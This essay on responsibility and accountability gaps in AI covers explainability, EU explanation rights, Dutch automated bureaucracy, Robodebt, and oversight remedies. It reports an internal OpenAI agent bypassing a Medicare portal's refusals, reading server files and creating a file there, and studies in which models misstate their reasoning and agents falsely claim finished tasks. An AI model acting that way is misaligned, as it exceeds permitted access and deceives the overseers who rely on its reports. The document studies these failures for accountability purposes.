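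David Shoemaker, whose 2011 paper Smith was replying to, distinguishes three kinds of moral responsibility: attributability, answerability and accountability. Attributability concerns what an action or attitude shows about someone's character. He imagines a mother who still cares about her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Her love shows something about her, but Shoemaker sees no point in asking her to justify it. A person is answerable if others can assess the reasons she takes to justify her actions, and accountable, in his sense, if others may sanction her for breaking a demand on which a relationship rests.

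Two stories about a married couple illustrate the difference between answerability and accountability. In the first, Martha drops hints every anniversary about the gift she would like, but George misses them and gives her carnations, her least favourite flowers, and she is quietly disappointed. In the second, she discovers that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks she holds George answerable in the first story and accountable in the second.

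Smith replies that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility there is. George is answerable in both stories, and Martha reacts more strongly to the affairs because they are a much worse failing. If Martha lost her temper over the carnations, nothing about George or his conduct would have changed, so it would be odd if her anger gave him a different kind of responsibility. Smith suspects that the mother's love does rest on reasons, such as the kindness her son once showed her, but admits that examples can't settle this.

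On both views, a person can owe an answer without deserving blame. Shoemaker treats owing an answer and deserving blame as separate, and Smith holds that an answerable person is open to criticism only if she turns out to have violated a moral norm.

### Owing an answer without being to blame

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses the running example of a research-group leader who lets an AI agent manage her correspondence. Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a slot that is already full. But students tend to ask at short notice, so the agent disproportionately turns away students who need supervision. The leader made none of these decisions, and no single one would have looked wrong to her.

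A student who got no supervision can ask her to explain. She may be able to justify the pattern, if the other commitments really were more urgent. She may concede that it was wrong but have the excuse that she could not reasonably have known what her instructions left out. She could also show that the harm lay outside what her role required her to guard against, or that the agent didn't cause it. If she can give none of these replies, she can acknowledge what happened and apologise. The question of blame arises only if she can neither justify nor excuse the pattern.

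It is harder to say what the leader owes if she did everything right and the harm was unforeseeable. Suppose the agent leaks a confidential draft through a kind of exchange that had never come up before. Shoemaker objects, as Baum and colleagues report, that a person is answerable only if she had the opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against what she did. The leader had no such opportunity, so on his view she has nothing to answer for. Kiener replies, and the paper agrees, that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against leaks in general, and that taking precautions is already a way of responding to the reasons against a leak. The paper calls this strict answerability, after strict offences in law, because it does not depend on fault.

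The reply shows that the leader can answer for her precautions. Shoemaker could accept that and still deny that she answers for the leak itself. The difference may not matter much to the colleague whose draft is now circulating, since either way he would ask her what she told the agent about confidential work and how often she looked at what it was sending.

### Three ways to get no answer

Sometimes nobody is obliged to answer. The family in the housing case has no dealings with the vendor, whose staff may honestly believe they owe explanations only to the city office. Baum and colleagues would disagree, because they think the people whose interests a role is meant to protect have the power to demand an answer from whoever holds it. An organisation that supplies a faulty system can be answerable too. If this is right, a moral obligation to answer is rarely missing, though the family may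 have no recognised way to invoke it.

In other cases someone is obliged to answer but can't. The clerk at the counter owes the family reasons but has only a score. One cause is opacity, when even the people who built a system can't follow how it reached an output. Another is the division of work. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a longer chain of decisions makes it harder for each participant to see what part they played and whose reasons governed the whole. The people who maintained the register, set the cut-off and wrote the letter template might each explain their own step fully and honestly, and the family could still be unable to piece together why the payment stopped. Baum and colleagues insist that people remain entitled to an answer even when nobody can reconstruct what the agent weighed.

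Some people could answer but have no incentive or occasion to. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that companies keep the workings of their products secret to guard against industrial espionage and to tie customers to the company's own support services. Gardner doubts that corporations can wish to have acted for good reasons at all, which would leave them only with the motive of avoiding unpleasant consequences. He also observes that the threat of such consequences pushes people to deny that they were responsible agents rather than face up to what they did, so harsher penalties are not a simple fix. Sometimes only the occasion is missing, as when someone who has seen the logs would be willing to talk but the family never gets to meet them.

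### The doctor and the diagnosis

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate the gap with a doctor who uses a deep-learning system to diagnose patients. Its developers trained it on cases with well-established diagnoses. The doctor can't see how it tells a positive case from a negative one, and to a large extent neither can its designers. When her patient asks for the reasons behind the diagnosis, she can't give them.

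Suppose the system reports a tumour on a scan, the doctor recommends surgery, and the patient asks why. He may want to know how the system arrived at its output, which is a question about causes. Or he may want to know why the doctor relies on that output, which is a request for justification in Smith's sense. The doctor can't answer the first question, but she may have an excellent answer to the second. Perhaps the developers tested the system on thousands of patients like him, it missed fewer tumours than experienced radiologists did, and a biopsy confirmed its finding. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without fully understanding how it works, and they have justified it to patients in much the same way.

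The doctor might explain her reliance on the system without justifying it. If she says "The hospital bought it and we all use it", she tells the patient only how the system came to be used, so she is hardly better placed to answer the patient than the clerk with the score.

A doctor who recommends surgery because of an AI system's reading of a scan can at best cite the system's good track record. That record supports relying on the system in general, but it can't show whether the system is wrong about this scan. If the doctor had read the scan herself, she could have pointed to the shadow that worried her, and a colleague could have replied that it was only a fold in the tissue. When the system gives only a verdict, the colleague has no reasons to dispute and can only run another test. The patient therefore loses less when the output is one piece of evidence among several, and most when the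 surgery depends on it alone.

If the diagnosis is wrong, the doctor owes the patient an explanation whether or not she was careful. She can give a good one, and may well be blameless, if she knew how the system had performed and checked its diagnosis. If she never asked which patients the developers had tested it on, she still has to explain herself but can say little in her defence.

### Is explainable AI the remedy?

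Explainable AI is the research field that tries to make systems like this one understandable. Some methods produce models simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, such as a short formula that adds up weighted factors. Others leave the model opaque and generate an explanation after each decision, for example by listing the factors that counted most or describing a small change to the input that would have changed the result.

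Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that explainability is not enough to close responsibility gaps. An explanation may be available only after the event, and only to a few specialists with a long time to study the system. That may satisfy an investigator, but a family could have been evicted by then. Such an explanation also does not show that anyone could have predicted the behaviour or knew they had a duty to prevent it. If the confusion is about how several organisations divided the work, a more explainable model does not resolve it.

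They also argue that explainability is not necessary. Someone who knows that a system is opaque, understands its limits and is aware of her duty to prevent harm can answer for the decision to use it. The military commander and the car-company manager are in this position, since both knowingly put an unpredictable machine into service. They add that the argument is more controversial for developers, who have less say in such decisions than managers.

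The second argument shows that an opaque system need not leave a gap in responsibility for the decision to use it. But someone who can explain that decision may still be unable to tell the family what happened to its payment. To get the money back, the family needs someone to find the stale entry. Explanations of particular outputs are probably most valuable when an input was wrong and only the affected person would recognise the mistake.

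Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, think that responsible use requires explainable systems, but they warn that explanations produced after a decision can shift blame onto the wrong parties, including the system itself. People blame one another partly for the reasons on which they act, so a system that appears to give reasons may start to look blameworthy. Explanations can also make the system seem more capable than it is. Attention then shifts away from the people who built it.

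The other is the person the decision affects. A bank's system may tell an applicant that he would have got the loan with more collateral. This suggests that he controlled the outcome, although he may have no more to offer. If he is refused again, it can look like his own fault. Developers choose which explanations people see, so they can exploit both effects to keep attention away from themselves.

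Lima and colleagues inferred that explainable systems may attract more blame. They drew on earlier studies, which found that people blame algorithms for harm, rely on them too much and misuse their explanations. They did not run an experiment to compare blame with and without explanations, so it is unclear how much weight the inference deserves. It is plausible, and it fits the finding in Carro and Lagnado's studies that people readily blame an AI that seems to choose for itself. The practical advice from Lima and colleagues doesn't depend on the inference. They recommend choosing a simple model that people can follow over an opaque one with an explanation attached, and testing explanations on the people who will receive them.

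### Do an AI agent's own reasons count as an answer?

If the family could put its question to the agent that wrote the letter, the agent would reply fluently. On Gardner's account, this reply is an answer only if it gives the reasons the agent acted on, and there is good evidence that such replies often don't.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal steps the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku took to add 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached the result, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as taught in school. That method also gives the correct sum, but the model had not used it.

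In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested the reasoning that some models write before they answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and later ones may do better or worse, but the experiment shows that sensible written reasoning can leave out what changed the answer.

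Agents may also misreport what they did, not just why they did it. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which Shapira and colleagues attacked working agents to find their weaknesses. Some agents reported completing a task when the state of the computer system showed that they had not.

People invent reasons too, so unreliability alone can't disqualify an agent. Baum and colleagues hold that if a system's outputs respond to reasons robustly enough, those reasons can faithfully explain what it does. This suggests a check that doesn't rely on the agent's own account. The vendor could correct the stale entry and run the family's file again. If the score rises above the cut-off, the entry made the difference.

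Even a faithful report from the agent would not close the gap by itself. The family would learn from it what led to the letter, but somebody would still have to say whether that was a good enough reason to stop their rent payment, and apologise if it wasn't. That person could use the agent's report as evidence.

### Legal rights to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles a person subject to a fully automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". When Lima and colleagues were writing in 2022, courts had not yet settled what this meant.

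A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's finances too weak. On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held in case C-203/22 that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. If the agency believes it would have to reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

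The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. Lima and colleagues worry about this kind of explanation because it can make a refusal look like the applicant's own doing. It would work well in the housing case, though, because a family told "With one income on file, your payment would have continued" would know what to correct.

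Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't have to be fully automated, so she could still claim an explanation if a clerk had signed the letter. The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Diagnostic software generally counts as high-risk under other provisions, as a medical device, so the doctor's patient would normally need another legal basis for demanding an explanation.

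It is not entirely clear when Article 86 takes effect. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the August 2026 date may still formally apply to it. But the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, so an office could argue that it has no practical effect until the rules on those systems apply, which is December 2027 for the uses in the third annex.

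Both rights mainly address the lack of an obligation to explain. They also give an organisation a reason to find out how its systems work before someone asks. But a housing office that can't get this information from its vendor may still send the family a letter that explains very little.

### Stating the reasons beforehand

Baum and colleagues propose that the person who deploys an agent (the "principal") should state her reasons before it starts work. If she had to approve each action, the agent would save her no time, and if she only reviewed the overall results, she might notice a harmful pattern too late. They therefore want her to write a "normative agenda" that sets out the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand over to a person. She then compares the agent's actions with the agenda and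 revises the agenda.

An agenda for the housing office might have put keeping families housed ahead of closing files quickly, and barred agents from stopping a payment because of an old register entry until an employee had called the family. When the family later asks for reasons, the questions are whether the agenda was adequate to the office's role and whether anyone checked the results often enough. These questions can be answered even if nobody foresaw this particular letter, including in cases where Matthias would have found that nobody had control.

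Writing the reasons down beforehand also makes it harder to invent better ones afterwards. But an office can produce an agenda and a schedule of reviews for show, a risk Baum and colleagues acknowledge. They say that a million machine-readable justifications are no use if no human can read them, and that if a high-risk agent can't be made open to real oversight, nobody should deploy it yet.

Their claim to have closed the gap is a narrow one. Strict answerability guarantees that someone owes an account of any harm that falls within the principal's role, but not that she can explain what the agent did or will agree to meet the people it harmed. The proposal also covers only a single human principal, not cases in which the principal is an institution or several people share the oversight. The city's housing office is an institution, so before anyone could apply the proposal there, the city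 would have to decide which official writes the agenda and has to face the family.

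## When can public institutions not call anyone to account?

When an official tells the family why its payment stopped, only that household gets an explanation. If the same outdated register stopped payments to hundreds of others, most of them may never ask why, and a city council, court or audit office has to find out what happened and act on it. A public accountability gap exists when such a body can't do this, either because the people it questions can't explain themselves or because it lacks the knowledge or power to make them explain.

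### From explanation to consequences

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) breaks public accountability into four steps: the actor explains and justifies its conduct, the forum asks questions, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens chose this narrow definition because people were using "accountability" for almost any good quality in a government, such as openness, fairness or efficiency, which made it hard to check whether a given agency was accountable.

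On this definition, publishing information is not enough for accountability. An agency that puts its source code online is more transparent, but perhaps nobody reads the code, and nobody has to react to it. Bovens argues that an agency is held to account, rather than just volunteering information, only if it could face a sanction, even if the forum never uses it. He also counts informal consequences, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. Audit offices and ombudsmen can usually only expose a failure and suggest improvements, so they rely on parliament to press the minister, who can press the agency.

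AI can interfere with each step. The head of the housing office may not know why the agents stopped the payments, or may know and prefer not to tell. Both are failures of the actor. The council may also never learn that there is anything to explain. When a clerk keeps refusing people, they complain about that clerk by name, but a family that gets a confidently worded letter from a computer may assume it is correct.

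The council has to know whom to question. The problem of many hands makes this difficult, and Bovens describes four ways round it. A forum can hold to account the whole organisation, its head, any member for what the group did, or each member for her own part. Parliaments mostly choose the head, who takes the blame in public and deals with her subordinates internally. This works only for people under the head's authority. The head of the housing office can discipline a clerk, but she has no authority over the vendor's engineers and may not know which of them set the cut-off.

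Judging requires a standard. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who holds that accountability involves formulating such standards, establishing facts and building up the means to sanction. Councillors have some idea of how many mistakes a competent clerk makes, but they have no comparable figure for a chain of AI agents. If they take one from the vendor, the vendor is setting the standard by which it will be judged, much as Uber did in Tempe.

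Public institutions can fail to impose consequences even if every earlier step went well. The council can dismiss the head of the office, but the most it can do to the vendor may be to end the contract, and it will hesitate to do that if the office can no longer pay anyone's rent without the vendor's software. Better records would not help, because the council already has a good explanation but can't act on it.

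Even when there are many forums, none of them may cover the problem. Bovens lists at least five kinds: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. Each applies its own criteria, so an auditor might check the housing office's spending and a court the legality of one letter, while nobody asks whether the scoring made sense. A doctor who makes a serious error may also have to face a disciplinary tribunal of her peers, but most data analysts have no such tribunal.

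### Where the discretion went

Forums developed many of their methods for a kind of government office that has partly disappeared. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes this change in the Dutch student grant system. The system began as a "street-level" bureaucracy, Michael Lipsky's term for an office whose staff deal with citizens in person and have wide discretion. Officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They might give a girl a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department sometimes saw a student arrive by car and decided the student could pay for his own education.

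Governments restrained such officials by requiring a superior's signature, having lawyers check decisions in advance, and letting citizens object or go to court. All these controls apply to a decision about a particular person.

The grants office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Later, in what Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucracy, officials filled in fixed electronic forms and the software determined much of the outcome. In a system-level bureaucracy, no official handles the ordinary case. The people who design the software decide in advance what counts as income, which database to consult and which files need human review.

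*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that a computer made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014, in a scheme with just under 2 million claimants. Computers also decided about 90% of the 11 million Dutch tax returns submitted each year. Discretion had moved to software developers and then also to data analysts, who look for patterns such as signs of fraud and so influence whom officials investigate. At the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers worked in a separate building and regularly proposed changes to the system. Management had to approve the changes, but in practice the developers steered much of the software.

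Ministers and senior managers are still formally in charge, and the minister still answers to parliament. But a minister who approves a link between two databases may not realise that she is also deciding who will lose a benefit. Similarly, a judge who reviews one decision may find that the software applied the rule correctly, even though somebody made a mistake in translating the law into that rule.

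The old offices were not very accountable either. Zouridis and colleagues point out that the Netherlands had no independent judge for administrative affairs until the end of the 1980s, and that officials faced hardly any outside scrutiny. Automation has also made decisions faster and removed the prejudices of individual case officers. If a programmer wrote the rule about sewing into the software today, it would affect every woman who applied, but an auditor could in principle find it. In the two Dutch agencies, though, finding it would have been very hard, because the programs had grown by additions over many years and even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process.

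### Technical, organisational and legal black boxes

Following the legal scholar Guido Noto La Diega, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a "black box" can be organisational or legal as well as technical. The doctor's diagnostic software is a technical black box. In an organisational one, each part may be understandable, but the parts are spread over so many teams and agencies that nobody sees the whole. In a legal one, somebody understands the system but has a right to keep it secret, for instance under a contract or as a trade secret.

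The Dutch agencies had an organisational black box without any advanced AI. When a child is born, the municipality sends the registration to the bank that pays child benefit, and the bank's decision goes to another agency that pays a means-tested supplement. The income that the tax authority sets for a citizen also goes into a national database on which other agencies rely. If that figure is wrong, a parliament that asks about a refused benefit will hear that the agency correctly used the figure it received. Correcting the error can also be difficult. Zouridis and colleagues found that staff sometimes could not delete a withdrawn decision from the system and could only add a note that it was inaccurate.

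As an example of the legal kind, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes private contractors that ran welfare systems for US states and could not or would not disclose the reasons for their mistakes. A city could avoid some of this by writing a right of inspection into the contract, but it would still need someone who could understand what the contractor showed it.

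### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, did great damage even though its technology was not a black box. It ran from 2015 to 2019 under the department that later became Services Australia. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only annual figures. The program divided the year's earnings by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported.

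Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and then claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The tax office had a record of her earning A$26,000 that year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The government claimed she owed a debt unless she could show otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

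Officials had previously used the same comparison only as a reason to look into a case, and they often checked with the employer. Automation removed most of this work, and the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week at the peak. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

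Several forums could have stopped this earlier. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way would not be lawful without new legislation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but officials kept relevant information from the Ombudsman's office, according to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, and each applied only to the person who had appealed. The department neither challenged the rulings in a higher court nor changed the scheme. The government conceded only in November 2019, when a test case was before the Federal Court.

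According to The Canberra Times' *New Services Australia boss to face big test at estimates*, Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, found the scheme neither legal nor fair. Consequences for individuals came even later, in 2024, when the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct.

Any of the officials could have explained dividing by 26 to parliament in a minute, so a more explainable program would have changed very little. Automation made the scheme enormous and removed the case officer who might have noticed that someone had changed jobs. But people chose the formula, ignored the legal advice and withheld information. The Ombudsman lacked the facts. The tribunal had them and judged correctly, but its rulings did not affect the other debts.

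### An AI agent in the Medicare portal

In 2026 an AI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, the public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to Medicare's statistics portal.

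The portal refused some of the agent's requests, but the agent found a way around the refusals. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

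| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, during a review of past training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline |
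| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, taking almost two months to notice the breach and another four weeks to report it. The government then took two more weeks to tell the public. On 18 September the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement that neither side would disclose anything without the other's approval. There can be good reasons for this, since publicity may attract other attackers and his team was still checking the logs. But the portal had already been offline for three days, and an agency that has to explain itself to parliament also benefits from choosing when parliament finds out.

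### The hearing of 6 October

Parliament's joint select committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney less than two weeks after the announcement. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised and conceded that the response "was not good enough". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

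The company explained, the committee asked questions and the chair passed judgement, but the company had no obligation to report the breach. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that it was up to them whether to report such a breach. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. The committee could hold a hearing only because OpenAI had told the government about the breach. To find out whether there had been others, it had to rely largely on OpenAI's review of its own records.

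Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear before an Australian inquiry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) notes that his presence would have attracted more coverage. If the main sanction is public embarrassment, sending a less famous executive reduces it. A separate Senate inquiry had also asked Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in writing to appear, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026). An Australian committee has no practical way to compel a witness who stays in the United States.

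Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a good quality in officials or organisations, from accountability as a mechanism through which a forum can hold them to account. Kwon's apology and his promises to report sooner are some evidence of the virtue, but they don't supply the mechanism, because a company that gives an account voluntarily can stop doing so.

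Parliament had more power over its own government. The emails became public on 23 November because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them and the responsible minister tabled them. The national audit office, the ANAO, had also examined Services Australia. In 2024 it judged the agency's arrangements for managing cybersecurity incidents only "partly effective", as *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (GovTech Review, 2024) reported, and the agency agreed to its ten recommendations. It is hard to tell whether better compliance would have got OpenAI's email read sooner, but an agency can agree to recommendations without being ready for an incident.

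### What the Australian government did next

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. He told reporters that they included mandatory reporting by AI companies, but the third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, which would provide for a regulator able to evaluate models independently and impose significant penalties.

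Officials will also consider a new criminal offence. It could apply to developers whose models cause harm that they did not take reasonable measures to prevent, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which summarises a report in The Guardian. This would let a court judge the developer's precautions even when nobody intended the harm.

None of this is likely to affect OpenAI's position over the June breach. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which compiles other outlets' reporting, says that the agent broke no current law and that the company is not expected to face consequences. It also says that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. If so, neither the police nor a court has tested the claim that no law was broken. When the government announced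 its response, it released the review's recommendations but not its findings, so parliament could not check how well the measures fit what had gone wrong.

### Remedies for each step

The European Commission has the widest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can be used for many different tasks. It can demand documents from a developer, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, order changes, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that pose systemic risks must also report serious incidents. In principle, these powers cover every step from explanation to consequences. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they are put on the market. The agent in the Medicare case ran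 on an unreleased model, so OpenAI might have been able to argue that the rules did not apply even if the portal had been European.

Illinois's SB 315 relies on independent audits. Audits mainly help with questioning and judgement, because an auditor can examine records that a council or parliamentary committee would never see and would have trouble understanding. But somebody else usually has to act on the findings, as with the audit offices Bovens describes. An auditor also needs criteria, and if these come from the developer's own safety policy, the audit can show that the company followed the policy but not that the policy was adequate.

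The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, as an official confirmed in Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026). The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and testify, a power the Australian committee did not have over executives in California. But it judges companies only by the laws it enforces, and a break-in at a foreign government's website may have little to do with those laws. It also normally investigates in private, so parliaments and the public may learn nothing unless it brings a case or settles.

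The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the weakest of these. President Trump signed it with the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). These measures may well help a company find out what its own systems are doing, and so explain it. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that ignored it would risk bad publicity and perhaps the president's displeasure, but he would be free to overlook the breach.

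| Arrangement | Step it mainly repairs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's planned reporting duty and regulator | Explanation, with penalties for companies that break the rules | Not yet law |
| European Commission's powers | All four steps | May not reach models still in development |
| Independent audits under Illinois SB 315 | Questioning and judgement | Others usually have to act on the findings |
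| FTC investigation | Questioning | Limited to certain laws, and mostly private |
| White House accord | Explanation, mostly inside the company | No enforceable consequence |

A reporting duty like the one Australia plans would have addressed the most obvious failure in the Medicare case, the four weeks when OpenAI knew about the breach and the government did not. It would have done less about the almost two months before that, when OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. The duty might even discourage companies from looking for breaches, if finding one exposes them to penalties. Head Topics says companies that report in time are expected to get some protection from penalties, which would reduce that risk, but someone in the company still has to see checking as part of the job.

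## Who is taking care before harm happens?

A reporting duty applies only after something has gone wrong. Stopping an AI agent from getting into a government server requires people who see preventing harm as part of their job and are in a position to do it. An active responsibility gap exists where such people are missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci wrote in 2021 that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet discussed this as a separate gap.

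### Obligation and virtue

Bovens lists five features of active responsibility. An actively responsible person notices when someone is about to violate a norm, considers the consequences of her actions, makes her own moral judgements, follows a consistent code that others can check, and takes the duties of her role seriously. An official like this would have wondered, without being told to, how old the housing register was.

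The list combines two kinds of responsibility that *Varieties of responsibility* distinguishes. Responsibility as obligation is a duty to see to it that something is the case, for example that a register is accurate. Responsibility as virtue is the ability and inclination to act on such duties. A data manager has the obligation from her first day at work, even if she is careless and lacks the virtue. A conscientious clerk in another department may have the virtue, although the register is not his job.

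Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use this distinction to divide the gap in two. There is a gap in obligation when a person doesn't see a duty as hers, and a gap in virtue when she does but lacks the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

Their example of the first is a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that its products benefit the public by making life more comfortable, and that it isn't her responsibility to limit their effects on people's well-being, privacy or political freedom. She may have learned this from her education or from the engineering and business culture around her. They find the same attitude among the social network developers in the documentary *The Social Dilemma*. Telling her to try harder would be pointless, because as she sees it she is already doing her job well. "Gap in obligation" is a slightly misleading name, since the manager does have the obligation,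 and there would be no gap if she didn't.

In their other example, soldiers know that they must follow international law when using a new AI-based weapon. They may still break it because they have had too little technical training or haven't yet learned to resist pressure from their superiors and the people around them. These problems need different remedies. Suppose the system marks a building as a military target using week-old images. One soldier doesn't know enough about the system to ask how old the images are, and a course might help him. Another knows they are a week old but fires because his commander is impatient. He needs courage and probably some protection from his commander.

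A soldier might spot the error and want to object, but be unable to stop the weapon before it fires two seconds later. "Virtue" is an odd word for what he lacks, because nothing is wrong with his character or knowledge. Being able to fulfil a duty therefore has to include having the time and power to do so, and having better people doesn't make up for a lack of either.

### Why engineers may not know what their job includes

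Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute the manager's behaviour to more than selfishness, drawing on Udo Pesch, who argues that engineers have no settled social role. Philosophers, statesmen and scientists have thought for centuries about what the state, the market and science are for, and people built these institutions partly on those ideas. Technology never received the same attention and became part of the other institutions more or less by accident.

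An engineer can therefore see herself as a scientist who looks for truth, a technician who makes things work, or a businesswoman who wants a larger market share. Each role has its own idea of good work. Pesch thinks that in practice engineers fall back on the routines of their professional network, which leave little room for the values of wider society. A researcher at an AI company might publish a paper and help launch a product on the same day without being expected in either role to ask who could get hurt.

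This account is incomplete, because engineers have long had norms of their own. Whitbeck points out in *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering* that many engineering societies had written codes of ethics for their members by the middle of the twentieth century. But a code is of limited use to someone who doesn't think it applies to her decision, and many of the people who build AI systems never joined such a society. Pesch's remedy is closer to what public accountability requires. He wants forums where engineers have to discuss and defend the values in their designs, because he doubts that individuals can work these out alone.

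### A gap without any harm

Suppose the housing office runs its agents for a year and every entry they use happens to be up to date. No family loses its payment, so there is nobody to blame, no letter to explain and no scandal for the council to investigate. But nobody is checking the register, so the active responsibility gap exists from the first day. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe a similar duty of moral control, which a manager can neglect long before a machine injures anyone.

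Finding a responsibility gap before harm happens requires looking at how people have divided the work. A duty may belong to nobody. *The Food Warden*, a paper on synthetic biology, describes a field in which designers can build in safety mechanisms but it isn't clear who is responsible for deciding what safety means. In other cases, someone has a duty but can't fulfil it, or someone gives a warning and nobody has to respond.

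| Sign of a gap | How to check before any harm | A case |
|---|---|---|
| A duty that belongs to nobody | Ask everyone separately who deals with a particular danger, and compare the names | The housing office and its vendor each assume that the other has checked the register |
| A duty without the time or authority to fulfil it | Work out how long the overseer has for each decision, and whether she can stop the system without asking anyone | Uber puts a single operator in its test car and relies on her to notice whatever the software misses |
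| A warning that nobody has to act on | Pick some old warnings and find out who received them and what they did | Robodebt goes ahead despite the government lawyers' advice |

Arithmetic is often enough to tell whether a reviewer has too little time. If the housing agents close 600 files a day and one employee has seven hours to review them, she has 42 seconds for each. However conscientious she is, she can't read a family's records in that time. The office could also put a false entry into some test files and see whether she catches it.

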